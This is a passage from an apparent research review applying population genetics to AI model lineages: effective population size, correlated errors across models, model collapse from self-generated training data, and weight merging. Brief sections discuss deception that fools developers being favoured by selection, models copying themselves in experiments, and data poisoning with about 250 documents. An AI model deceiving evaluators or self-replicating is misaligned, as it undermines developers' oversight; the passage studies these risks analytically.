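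*Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry's longer version of a commentary in the same journal, answers several of these points. One objection in the April paper was that even if the original developer selects for docility, users and platforms may later select for engagement or the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that users and platforms are still breeders, even if some have bad aims, and that thousands of farmers with different preferences produced the crops of the Middle Ages. Boudry also notes that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. Boudry argues that deception seems to reduce fitness, because companies respond by retraining their models and selecting against it in later releases.

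In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people will have to judge them by their behaviour instead of their inner workings, which limits testing for rare catastrophic failures. The reply gives no figures, but the arithmetic for a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses supports the point. Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, which could lead to an ecosystem scenario.

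Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that people will have to judge AI by its behaviour, but points out that animal breeders did the same until recently. The comparison offers limited reassurance, because breeders who selected bulldogs for flat faces also gave them breathing problems, even though people controlled the dogs' reproduction. Control over reproduction lets people act against the flaws they notice and care about, but it does not make s positive for other flaws.

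Boudry also argues that a deployed model has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone, because its future propagation does not depend on whether the deception succeeds. This may be a good reason not to attribute selfish goals to the model, but selection does not require such goals. The agents in the token market had no goals of their own about price, and their accuracy still collapsed. Deception can spread in the same way if developers choose among candidate models by scores that deception raises.

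Boudry and Harris may therefore both be right, about different kinds of deception. Retraining works against deception that developers detect, but deception that fools them can improve a candidate's chances. Retraining could even favour subtle deception if it removes only the obvious forms. Which effect is stronger depends on how much deception developers detect, and none of these writers measures that.

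In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. They propose assessing five properties of an AI deployment: whether it can create new instances of itself, which changes persist, how variation arises, what selects among the variants, and which outside resources the system can reach. They also want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, merged models and the models used as graders.

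Developers could use similar records of candidates to estimate s for a flaw discovered later. Suppose 30% of all candidates had the flaw, but only 10% of those used to build successors did. Flawed candidates would then have been about a quarter as likely as sound ones to become parents, so s would be about 0.74. If 45% of the parents had the flaw, selection would have favoured it. Developers would have to keep the rejected candidates as well, so that they could test them for flaws that nobody knew about at the time.

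## How large the effective population is

What happens to a flaw depends on the effective population size, Ne, as well as on s. Drift depends on how many candidates leave successors, so Ne can be much smaller than the number built. If a company builds 100 candidates and only one leaves successors, selection may fail to remove a flaw with s well above 1/100, even though it would work against that flaw if Ne were 100.

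### Why Ne falls below the head count

The formula for Ne is simplest when every individual has one parent and the population stays the same size. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, give it as

Ne = (N − 1) / V

where N is the number of individuals and V is the variance in the number of offspring they leave. Deffner and colleagues apply it to skills and customs that people learn from one another, but it works equally well for bacteria. In the Wright–Fisher model, where chance alone decides who reproduces, V is almost exactly 1 and Ne equals N. Anything that makes family sizes more unequal raises V and lowers Ne.

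Suppose a company builds 100 candidates, keeps one, and develops the next 100 candidates from it. That candidate leaves 100 offspring and the other 99 leave none. The average is 1, so

V = [(100 − 1)² + 99 × (0 − 1)²] / 100 = 99

and Ne = 99/99 = 1. If the company kept ten candidates, and each new candidate had a parent picked at random from those ten, Ne would be 10. In cases like this, Deffner and colleagues show, Ne is simply the number of parents, however many other individuals there are.

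Milder inequality also matters. Waples (2024), in *The Ne/N ratio in applied conservation*, gives examples in which ten animals leave 75 offspring. If half leave ten each and the other half leave five each, Ne is about 10. If one leaves 50, another leaves 25 and the rest leave none, Ne is 1.8. Siblings also tend to die together, for instance when a predator finds their nest, which makes family sizes even more unequal. Similarly, a company that finds a fault in a dataset may drop every AI candidate trained on it.

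Bottlenecks, such as the crash in the bacterial population, also lower Ne. Deffner and colleagues suggest that past bottlenecks may help explain why estimates of human Ne are around 10,000, even though about 8 billion people are alive. A company that kept 100 parents in each of nine generations and only one in the tenth would have an Ne of about 9 over the whole period.

Shared ancestry provides another way to measure Ne. If each individual's parent is drawn at random from N possible parents, two individuals share a parent with probability 1/N. In real populations this probability is usually higher, and Ne is 1 divided by it. In the company's new generation, every candidate has the same parent, so the probability is 1 and Ne is again 1.

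The same method works for open models. Laufer and colleagues' sibling counts from Hugging Face imply that two fine-tuned models picked at random have about a 1 in 150 chance of sharing a parent. The 191,072 fine-tuned models with a recorded parent therefore have an Ne of only about 150. This figure is rough because it pools models from different years.

### What to count

The answer also depends on which population we have in mind. The table compares five possibilities.

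| What we count | Head count | Ne | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies of one model | Possibly millions | 1, for flaws in the weights | Will the copies all fail in the same way? |
| Candidates within a company | 100 in the example | The number that become parents, here 1 | How quickly does the company lose variants that its tests cannot tell apart? |
| Frontier companies | Perhaps 10 | More than 10, if each builds on its own models | Will a sound alternative survive somewhere? |
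| Public models | 1.86 million on Hugging Face | About 150 for fine-tuned models | How far can a flaw in one popular model spread? |
| Training examples | Billions | Up to billions, but fewer if many are near-duplicates | How easily can a rare pattern in the data disappear from the next model? |

The gap between head count and Ne is largest for running copies. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and collected about 350 answers from each model to each of 529 questions. A model's errors varied little from one answer to the next. Averaging the answers of 30 copies typically reduced the error by only 1.7%, whereas averaging 30 answers with independent errors and no shared bias would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Running more copies gets more work done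 but adds almost no variety that selection could act on.

The figure for companies looks odd because Ne is normally below the head count. Suppose there are ten companies and each builds only on its own previous model. Every model then leaves exactly one successor, so V is zero and there is no drift between companies. If one company instead builds on a competitor's model, one model leaves two successors and another leaves none, so V is 0.2 and Ne is 45. Waples warns against accepting such high values uncritically in ecology, because they depend on the assumption that local populations never die out. AI companies can also fail, and they can train on each other's output.

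A company also has more than one Ne at a time. Deffner and colleagues stress that each learned trait has its own Ne, because people learn different things from different teachers. A new model might start from one model's weights, train on text from five others and be scored by a single grader. Ne would then be 1 for flaws in the weights or the grader, and perhaps 5 for flaws in the text.

The candidates within one company are the most relevant population when assessing whether a lineage will accumulate flaws. Their effective population size (Ne) will often be close to 1.

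### Candidates compared and parents kept

Selection seems to have no power when Ne is 1. With N = 1, Kimura's formula gives every new mutation a 100% chance of fixation, whatever the value of s. This is correct in the Wright–Fisher model, which uses the same number, N, for the offspring produced and for the parents of the next generation. A population of one therefore produces only one offspring, and there are no alternatives to select from.

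AI developers can choose how many candidates to compare and how many to keep separately. For example, a developer can build 100 candidates, compare them all and keep one. Suppose the developer keeps the top scorer, and half the candidates have a flaw that lowers their scores by one standard deviation of the other variation in scores, which is normally distributed.

| Candidates compared | Parents kept | Chance that the parent has the flaw |
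|---|---|---|
| 1, picked blindly | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 24% |
| 10 | 1 | 14% |
| 100 | 1 | 6% |

The number of parents is the same in every row, but selection gets much stronger as the number of candidates grows. Keeping more parents would weaken selection, because the best of 100 candidates scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, while the best ten average only about 1.7. Animal breeders face the same trade-off when they decide how many sires to use.

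The number of parents matters for flaws that the tests cannot detect, because comparing more candidates does not remove them. With a single parent, such a flaw is either in every candidate of the next generation or in none. With ten parents, candidates with and without the flaw would probably both survive for several generations, so the company would have some chance of discovering the flaw while it still had sound candidates to build on.

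The average rate at which undetectable flaws build up does not depend on population size, so keeping more parents would not slow it. A low Ne therefore does less harm to an AI lineage than the biological rule of thumb suggests, as long as the company compares many candidates and its tests can detect the flaws that matter.

### How independent the companies' models are

If one company's lineage picks up a hidden flaw, another company's may not have it. The protection this gives depends on how independently models from different companies fail, which researchers have tested in several ways.

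*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Counting agreement on all questions would be misleading, since two good models agree on most of them simply by being right. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported a higher figure on a specialised subject, with the models that failed a question choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

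A formula from survey statistics converts such correlations into an effective number of independent opinions. If k models have errors with an average correlation of r, the effective number is

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

This number measures how much information a panel of models provides, unlike the Ne of population genetics, which measures how fast variants drift. It still shows how much a head count can overstate variety. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven developers judging whether one statement followed from another. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) used a similar calculation for five models that sorted software. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The last two figures in the table come from putting the published correlations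 into the formula.

| Study | Models | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* | 5 | 0.52 (of answers, not errors) | 1.6 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 15 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so at Kohli's correlation even a thousand such models would amount to fewer than 2.6 independent ones. Humans are more varied. Kohli's measure was between 4.0 and 5.8 for human annotators on three sets of questions, and human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

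Models also give similar answers to prompts that have no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, gave open-ended prompts in 13 languages to 23 open models and scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning the same content. Answers from two different people averaged 0.66, answers from two different models 0.75, and repeated answers from one model 0.86. Switching models therefore adds some variety, but less than asking another person. Basque was the only language in which people's answers were more alike than those of different models.

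Models from different companies still differ in their flaws, so at least one usually gets the right answer. In the Colombian study, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. In Kohli's main test, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where fewer than one would be expected if the models were independent. At least one model was still right on the other 95% or so. Majority voting is a poor way to find the right answer, however. In the Colombian study, it got only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%.

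These studies measured mistakes about facts, reasoning and forecasts. Flaws such as dishonesty may be more or less correlated than those mistakes. Several of the models were also small or well behind those of late 2026, whose mistakes may be more correlated. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

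### Common descent or similar surroundings

Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both swim fast, not because they share a recent ancestor. Similarly, models may make the same mistakes because developers trained them on similar text for similar purposes, or they may have inherited those mistakes from a common source.

Some of the similarity follows descent. In Kim and colleagues' larger set of models, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. Many models on that leaderboard are versions of one another, so a shared architecture often means shared weights. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, picked the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the roughly 3,000 questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the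 two were related. Such close agreement on arbitrary details is hard to explain without a common origin, and biologists use similar evidence when they trace descent through DNA that has no function.

Other results suggest that models make similar mistakes for reasons other than shared descent. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers, so that models built from one another would not distort the result, and still found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. On Kim and colleagues' smaller leaderboard, a model's accuracy predicted its agreement with other models better than its company did. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not show that models from the same family made more similar errors than models from different families.

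Flawed questions could also make unrelated models fail together. Fortuna and Bertalanič found possible mistakes in the answers to 5.5% of their questions, but removing those questions hardly changed the shared errors. In Kohli's main test, item difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent judges.

Descent through data would be the hardest kind to detect, because a model trained from scratch on a competitor's output would count as unrelated in all these comparisons. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share sources of data, or that text written by one model may have ended up in the training sets of others. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that their correlations do not identify the cause, and the same is true of the other studies. A better test would be to train several models from scratch on separate collections of text, some written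 before language models existed, and see whether their errors still matched.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the companies' models inherited a flaw from one model's output, a developer could avoid it by excluding that output. If the flaw comes from ordinary web text or from a common way of grading answers, a model from a new company with no connection to the others would probably acquire it too. In genetic terms, that would be the same mutation arising repeatedly, and counting separate lineages would overstate the chance that one of them lacks the flaw.

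### Whether Ne applies to a decision

A sceptic could object that this misuses the concept of effective population size (Ne). Ne measures the strength of drift, which is random sampling, but a company chooses its next model deliberately, after weighing test results, cost and safety. If that choice involves no random sampling, there may be no Ne to calculate.

Biologists do calculate Ne when success is not a matter of luck. Waples gives each individual a weight, proportional to its chance of being the parent of any given offspring, and shows that

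Ne ≈ N / (1 + C²)

where C is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. The weights can reflect good genes as well as good fortune. If one of 100 candidates is certain to win, its weight is 1 and the others' weights are 0. C² is then 99 and Ne is 1, the same as when a company picks the winner out of a hat.

The two cases have the same result because a deliberate choice is still random with respect to anything that did not influence it. A company may choose a candidate model for its programming skill and also get whatever undetected habits it has. Chance also affects the choice itself. Test scores are noisy, and two training runs with the same data and code can produce different models if they start from different random weights or see the examples in a different order. Drift is therefore a reasonable description of what happens to flaws that have little or no effect on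 scores, but a poor one for flaws that developers can see.

Another form of the objection is harder to answer. According to *Protein evolution depends on multiple distinct population size parameters*, one Ne can serve many purposes because family trees in many kinds of population have the same statistical shape and differ only in their timescale. In that shape, lines of descent join two at a time as we trace them back, but they all join at once when a single candidate founds a whole generation. In the model in *Fractional coalescent*, an adjusted Ne works as long as the inequality between parents stays fixed, but the standard theory no longer fits if changing conditions make that inequality vary at random.

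AI companies change their methods with almost every model, and a frontier lineage has had fewer than ten main training runs. Putting one long-term Ne into formulas that assume thousands of similar generations would therefore give false precision. It is safer to report how many candidates the company compared in each round and how many it kept as parents.

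## Training on a model's output as genetic drift

Population genetics fits AI systems most closely when training examples, rather than candidate models, are treated as the individuals. If a model generates the training data for its successor, the successor trains on only a finite sample of what the old model could produce, and that sample may leave out rare words, facts or skills. For a simple enough model, this loss of rare items follows the equations of genetic drift exactly.

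Later models will probably train on a lot of AI-generated text. *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a survey of 900,000 English web pages that a crawler first found in April 2025. A detector flagged 74.2% of them as containing some AI-generated text.

### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes a decline it calls model collapse, in which each model's output pollutes the training data of the next. In early collapse, models lose rare material. In late collapse, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

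Researchers fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the cycle. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more text about churches, while the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers included a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set, performance declined only slightly.

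Shumailov and colleagues identified three sources of error. Only the first, that a finite sample can miss rare items, is genetic drift. The other two are that a network may be unable to represent the true pattern and that the training procedure may favour some patterns over others.

Whether the models had "collapsed" depends on the definition. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. They point out that in the Wikipedia experiment, error on real text rose, then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The models collapsed if collapse means producing any text the first model would never have written, but not if it means error that grows without limit.

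The original experiment discarded most or all of the old data each generation, and later work tested what happens when that data is kept. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, error on the original stories rose each generation. When the new stories were added to the earlier ones, error stayed level or fell. The larger training sets did not explain the difference, because error still rose, though more slowly, when equally large sets were written entirely by the latest model.

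Even with accumulation, models in the same study that generated pictures of faces slowly got worse and stopped drawing details such as glasses. A developer may also be unable to afford training on all the accumulated data, so Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, trained each model on a fixed-size random sample of it. Error rose faster than with full accumulation but more slowly than with replacement, and it usually levelled off.

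Schaeffer and colleagues consider full replacement unrealistic for main training runs, because the human-written web remains available after each new model. It is more plausible in the later stages of training. Gilestro cites documented cases in which over 98% of the alignment data was synthetic.

### Why refitting is the Wright–Fisher process

Consider a model that stores only how often each item occurs, where an item could be a word, a fact or a way of answering. One generation has two steps:

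1. The old model produces n examples, each drawn independently according to its stored frequencies.
2. The new model counts the items in those examples and divides by n to get its own frequencies.

This is the same procedure as drawing bacteria from the bag, so an item's frequency changes at random, as the mutant's did, and an item whose frequency reaches zero never returns.

We can measure diversity, H, as the chance that two items drawn from the model are different. Two draws from the new model amount to two picks from the n examples, with replacement. There is a 1/n chance that both picks land on the same example, in which case the items match. Otherwise they land on two separate examples, which differ with a probability equal to the old model's H. So, on average,

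new H = (1 − 1/n) × old H

With 200 examples, diversity falls by 0.5% per generation and halves in about 138 generations. With a billion examples, halving takes about 690 million generations. A frontier lineage has only a few generations, so drift does not threaten its overall diversity.

Rare items are more likely to be lost. The chance that an item with frequency p is missing from a sample of size n is (1 − p)^n, which is about e^(−np) when p is small. The table gives the chance of loss in a large training set if each generation's data fully replaces the previous generation's. The upper estimate for OpenAI's GPT line is nine generations.

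| Copies expected in the first sample | Lost in the first generation | Lost within nine generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 83% |
| 3 | 5% | 57% |
| 10 | less than 0.01% | 15% |
| 100 | practically never | practically never |

The same reasoning explains why accumulation works. If developers keep all earlier examples, the n new ones make up only 1/j of the pool in generation j. The factor for that generation is then 1 − 1/(nj²) instead of 1 − 1/n. These factors approach 1 so quickly that their product never falls to zero. It settles at

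sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

Kazdan and colleagues proved that the same expression gives the share of the original variance that survives when a model repeatedly fits a bell curve to accumulating data. With ten examples per generation, accumulating the data preserves about 84% of the variance indefinitely. Replacing the data each generation would leave about 35% after ten generations and eventually none.

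### The theorem and its conditions

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had already interpreted the loss of words in language models as Wright–Fisher drift, and Gilestro traces the idea to 2012 work on chains of learners. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) states the idea as a theorem about a body of text with M words.

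Each generation replaces a randomly chosen fraction α of the text's M words with words drawn according to their current frequencies, and keeps the rest. If a rare word has k copies, its next count is the number of copies kept plus the number redrawn, and the average remains k. When α is 1, the whole text is redrawn, so the new count comes from M independent draws, each with a chance k/M of producing the word, which is exactly the Wright–Fisher process.

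The chance that the word eventually disappears is 1 − k/M, whatever the value of α, so keeping some old text only slows the process. If each word counts as one individual, Ne is M/[α(2 − α)], so replacing a quarter of the text each generation makes Ne about 2.3 times as large as replacing all of it. Riis gives half this formula's value for Ne, following the convention for organisms with paired chromosomes.

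The match with genetic drift is exact only if the model stores only single-word frequencies, gives zero probability to words it has not seen, draws each word independently, and replaces the whole text each generation. Real language models meet none of the first three conditions, because they use long contexts and give every possible next token at least some probability. Riis uses the simple model to isolate forces that could also act on more complicated ones, and does not claim that real language models follow the theorem.

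Riis also ran a slightly more realistic model, which predicts each word from the previous two, on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. After 12 generations of full replacement, the three collections retained 47%, 45% and 41% of their vocabulary. They retained only 21%, 17% and 17% of their three-word sequences, because a phrase can disappear even when all its words remain. When a quarter of the text was new each generation, the collections retained between 83% and 86% of their vocabulary.

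### Networks copy with a bias

A trained network does not simply reproduce the frequencies in its data. Gilestro put several kinds of network through the same cycle of sampling and retraining, using artificial data with known frequencies, and compared the results with pure drift. Different kinds of network departed from drift in opposite directions.

Two sequence-generating networks smoothed the item frequencies, giving some probability to items they had never seen. They lost diversity more slowly than drift predicts, but kept producing items that did not belong. An image generator sharpened the frequencies, making common items more common, and lost diversity faster. Gilestro could reproduce either behaviour by adding one adjustable bias to the Wright–Fisher model.

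In an experiment on handwritten digits, Gilestro sorted the digits into thirty kinds by numeral and stroke thickness, and made some kinds rare. An image generator learned to draw them, and each later generation was a fresh copy trained only on the previous one's drawings. After fifteen generations, sharpening had reduced the thirty kinds to one blurred shape. When real digits made up about 10% of each training set, all thirty kinds survived.

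Drift alone takes on the order of n generations to reduce a population of size n to one variant. It could have caused this collapse in fifteen generations only if each training set held about ten drawings, so the network's bias must have caused most of it. The thirty-to-one result strongly supports the claim that retraining can destroy variety, but only weakly supports the claim that drift is the usual cause.

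Repeating the experiment is another way to tell drift from bias, because drift should move separate lineages in different directions, while a shared bias should move them in the same one. Liu and Han trained eight open language models on a shared pool of 2,100 texts that the models had written, restarting from their original weights each time. Over five generations, the frequency of common words such as "the" and "of" fell from 211 to 78 per thousand. All eight models changed in nearly the same direction, as did a second run with different random samples. None became repetitive, so this was more a change of style than a loss of variety.

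Yoon and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, on its own pictures and found a bias that users can control. They can do so through guidance, a setting that determines how strongly the prompt influences the image. With low guidance the pictures became blurred, and with high guidance they developed saturated colours and repetitive patterns. Yoon and colleagues modelled this as selection on the amount of fine detail. High guidance acted as if only the 5% of images with the most detail reproduced, and low guidance as if only the 30% with the least detail did.

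### Real data as immigration

Adding verified real data to each generation's training set, which Gilestro calls grounding, has the same effect in the simple model as immigrants from a large, unchanging population. Suppose each training set contains n examples from the previous model and m real ones. Diversity no longer falls to zero but settles at

H* × m(2n + m − 1) / (n + 2nm + m²)

where H* is the diversity of the real data. When m is much smaller than n, this is close to

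H* × 2m / (2m + 1)

The result does not depend on n, the size of the inherited sample. Tracing the ancestry of two examples back one generation at a time shows why. In each generation, the chance that they descend from the same example, which makes them identical, is about 1/n. The chance that one of them is a real example is about 2m/n, and in that case they are as likely to differ as two examples from the real data. Reaching a real example is 2m times as likely as reaching a shared ancestor, so it happens first in a fraction 2m/(2m + 1) of cases.

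Including one real example per generation preserves two thirds of the real data's diversity, and including ten preserves about 95%. Conservation biologists have a similar rule that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from becoming too genetically isolated. Gilestro tested the full formula in simulations with 1,000 items and 200 inherited examples per generation, and the results matched it to within 0.5%. Ten real examples made up about 5% of the training set in those simulations, but according to the formula, ten would preserve the same share of diversity in a set of two million.

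This rule offers limited reassurance because H depends mainly on common items. A lineage can lose most of its rare items and still have a high H. If the real data consisted of 1,000 equally common items, a lineage with 95% of the data's H would be only about as diverse as one with 20 equally common items. The formula also describes a long-run balance. With two million inherited examples and ten real ones, a lineage would need roughly 100,000 generations to approach it.

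The count of real examples is also the wrong measure when the learner is biased. Suppose training shifts some trait of the output, such as the brightness of images, by an amount b each generation, and a fraction g of each training set is real. The inherited examples carry the shift built up so far, the real ones carry none, and training then adds b again. The total shift, d, stops growing when

d = (1 − g)d + b, so d = b/g

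The shift levels off at 2b when half the data is real, at 10b when 10% is real, and at 200,000b when only ten examples in two million are real. In population genetics, likewise, how well migrants offset drift depends on their number, but how well they offset selection depends on their share of the population.

Experiments with biased learners suggest that even a large share of real data may not be enough. In Liu and Han's study, filling a quarter or half of the pool with fresh human text slowed stylistic change but did not stop it. After five generations, the models were only 0.7 and 1.7 generations behind a comparable group without human text. Yoon and colleagues reported that a standard measure of image error doubled within six rounds even when 90% of the images were real. By contrast, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that similar image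 models remained stable with 90% real data. It used fresh real samples in every generation, while Yoon and colleagues reused their original images, which may explain part of the difference.

### How much real data a rare item needs

A particular item can be lost even when overall diversity stays high. If an item has frequency p in the real data, the chance that a batch of m real examples contains it is about 1 − e^(−mp). An item that occurs once in 10,000 real examples therefore has about a 63% chance of appearing in a generation that includes 10,000 real examples, and about a 95% chance in one that includes 30,000.

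Gilestro treats 1/p as a minimum, because one copy in a large training set can easily be missing from the next model's output. A network may also fail to learn a fact from a single example. The formula does not include the size of the rest of the training set, so the budget needed depends on the rarest item that developers are unwilling to lose.

Real examples preserve more rare items when they are chosen deliberately. Gilestro divided the 1,000 items into ten topics. Using all the real examples on one topic preserved about half of its rare items, whereas spreading the same number over all ten preserved 7%. A company that wants its models to keep recognising a rare disease should therefore add real cases of that disease, since adding more real text in general would help very little.

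A small, fixed number of examples can introduce a flaw as well as preserve a skill. Gilestro cites research in which about 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the largest models were trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest.

### Lost knowledge and new flaws

The individuals in this theory are training examples, so its Ne is different from the number of candidates a company keeps as parents. In Gilestro's basic model, each generation has one parent model and one child. A lineage could have billions of varied training examples and still inherit a flaw from its only parent, and keeping ten parents would not restore a fact missing from all their training data.

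Drift also removes rare faults as readily as rare knowledge. Riis added unusual spellings to Austen's text and resampled it in the same cycle. Variant spellings became fewer and standard ones more common, but rare correct words disappeared too. If a harmful habit appears in one of a model's examples out of 10,000, drift alone is far more likely to eliminate it than to make it universal.

Losing an item can be a flaw, for instance if a model can no longer respond safely to a rare kind of emergency. But drift cannot create items, so new errors must come from elsewhere, such as a developer's mistake or the new items that the smoothing networks produce. The Wright–Fisher match therefore gives no estimate of U, the rate at which new flaws arise.

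Developers also filter what they train on, which breaks the assumption of random sampling. According to *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, retraining on synthetic data does not lead to collapse if a person or a better model checks the data. In *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters*, Han, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to choose which examples to keep, and this prevented collapse in simple statistical models. In Riis's theory, text keeps more of its complex structure when publishers select for correctness or quality than when they publish whatever the models generate.

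However, a filter helps only with the qualities it checks, and it can select only from the examples it receives. If the old model never mentions a rare side effect of a medicine, the successor will not learn of it, even if the filter removes every false statement about the medicine. Developers would have to notice the gap and supply the fact from another source.

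## Recombination, borrowing and the return to earlier versions

If one company's models have lost a rare fact or acquired a flaw, its developers can borrow from another company's lineage, which may still have the fact or lack the flaw. Recombination does something similar in organisms and protects them from Muller's ratchet. Developers can also go back to a saved version of their own model.

### How recombination repairs a genome

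Φ6, a virus that infects bacteria, is a convenient example because its genome has three separate segments. When two viruses infect the same cell, their offspring can take some segments from each. Suppose one parent has a harmful mutation in its large segment and the other has one in its medium segment. If each segment is equally likely to come from either parent, a quarter of the offspring have neither mutation, half have one, and a quarter have both. The offspring with neither mutation restore the class that the ratchet had removed. Those with both tend to die out, which removes two mutations at once.

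*Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024) reviews experiments in which virus populations lost fitness when researchers repeatedly reduced them to a single virus. Exchanging genome segments reversed this buildup of harmful mutations, known as Muller's ratchet. According to *Microbe Profile*, two viruses of low fitness could produce offspring fitter than either parent.

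A small amount of recombination can be enough to stop harmful mutations from accumulating. Hodač, Klatt and colleagues (2019) studied buttercups that produce most of their seeds by cloning, in *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation*. Seven of 107 seedlings were recombinants, or about 6% when averaged over the three mother plants. In the researchers' model, that rate restores the least damaged class within one generation. Without recombination, the ratchet in a population of 1,000 would click once every 32 to 3,570 generations, depending on the formula used.

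*Mutation accumulation in a hybrid parthenogenetic vertebrate* reports that a whiptail lizard that reproduces asexually has accumulated protein-altering mutations faster than the sexual species it came from. Gene conversion probably protects the Amazon molly, which also reproduces asexually, from this buildup, but *High Levels of Mitotic Gene Conversion Are Needed* concludes that conversion must be frequent to remove harmful mutations effectively.

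Gene uptake can stop Muller's ratchet even when the donor is less healthy than the recipient. In simulations from *Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet*, bacteria took up DNA from dead cells, which had more harmful mutations on average than living ones. Uptake therefore added more mutations than it removed, but it still stopped the ratchet if it re-created roughly one genome of the least damaged class per generation, because that class could then no longer die out by chance.

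Recombination needs selection that favours the repaired genomes, as well as a surviving sound copy of each gene. *Reversions mask the contribution of adaptive evolution in microbiomes* describes a simulated population of a billion gut bacteria in which recombination was 500 times as likely as mutation to restore a damaged site. Fitness still declined, because each repair brought too small an advantage to spread before more mutations occurred. Singhal and colleagues point out that recombination can also do harm by separating genes that work well together.

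### Merging weights

An AI lineage could benefit in the same way if developers could take the sound parts of another system without its flaws. The main ways of borrowing differ in how far they allow this.

| What developers borrow | What they can choose | What may come with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, by merging | Which models to merge, and in what proportions | Every parent's flaws, usually weakened |
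| Outputs, by distillation | The questions, and which answers to keep | Flaws in those answers, and possibly hidden traits |
| Code and published methods | Single functions, settings or ideas | Unnoticed faults in the chosen part |
| Training data | Single documents | Errors that the filter misses |

Merging combines the weights of several models into one model. According to *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), it has become popular because it needs no further training and can run on consumer graphics cards. The paper's software pairs merging with an evolutionary search, which makes many merged models, estimates how good each one is, and breeds from the best.

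The simplest method is to average the weights. Suppose two models come from the same base model, with weights W, and fine-tuning has changed the first by a and the second by b. Their average is

W + a/2 + b/2

If one of two parent models has a useful skill and a flaw that the other lacks, averaging their weights halves the changes behind both. With ten parents, a change found in only one shrinks to a tenth. In the virus Φ6, by contrast, an offspring either gets a damaged segment or doesn't, so some offspring have none of the damage. A network's behaviour is not proportional to its weights, so a flaw might disappear when its change is halved or survive almost intact.

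Gilestro compares averaging to blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring are a mixture of their parents. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin argued against Darwin that under this theory a rare improvement would be halved at every cross and soon swamped. Genes avoid this problem because each one is inherited whole or not at all. The nearest equivalent for models is routing, which keeps several specialised models intact and sends each question to the one trained for it. Routing preserves each specialist's skill in full, along with any flaw that affects the questions it receives.

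Gilestro tested both methods on specialist models, each trained for list puzzles, string puzzles or arithmetic. Each specialist was a frozen base model with a LoRA adapter, and an automatic checker marked the answers. Each score is the share of correct answers across all three kinds of task.

| Base model and tasks | Best specialist | Merged model | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights, easy tasks, five training runs | 0.59 | 0.65 | – |
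| 7 billion weights, easy tasks, three runs | 0.81 | 0.87 | – |
| 7 billion weights, hard tasks, three runs | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

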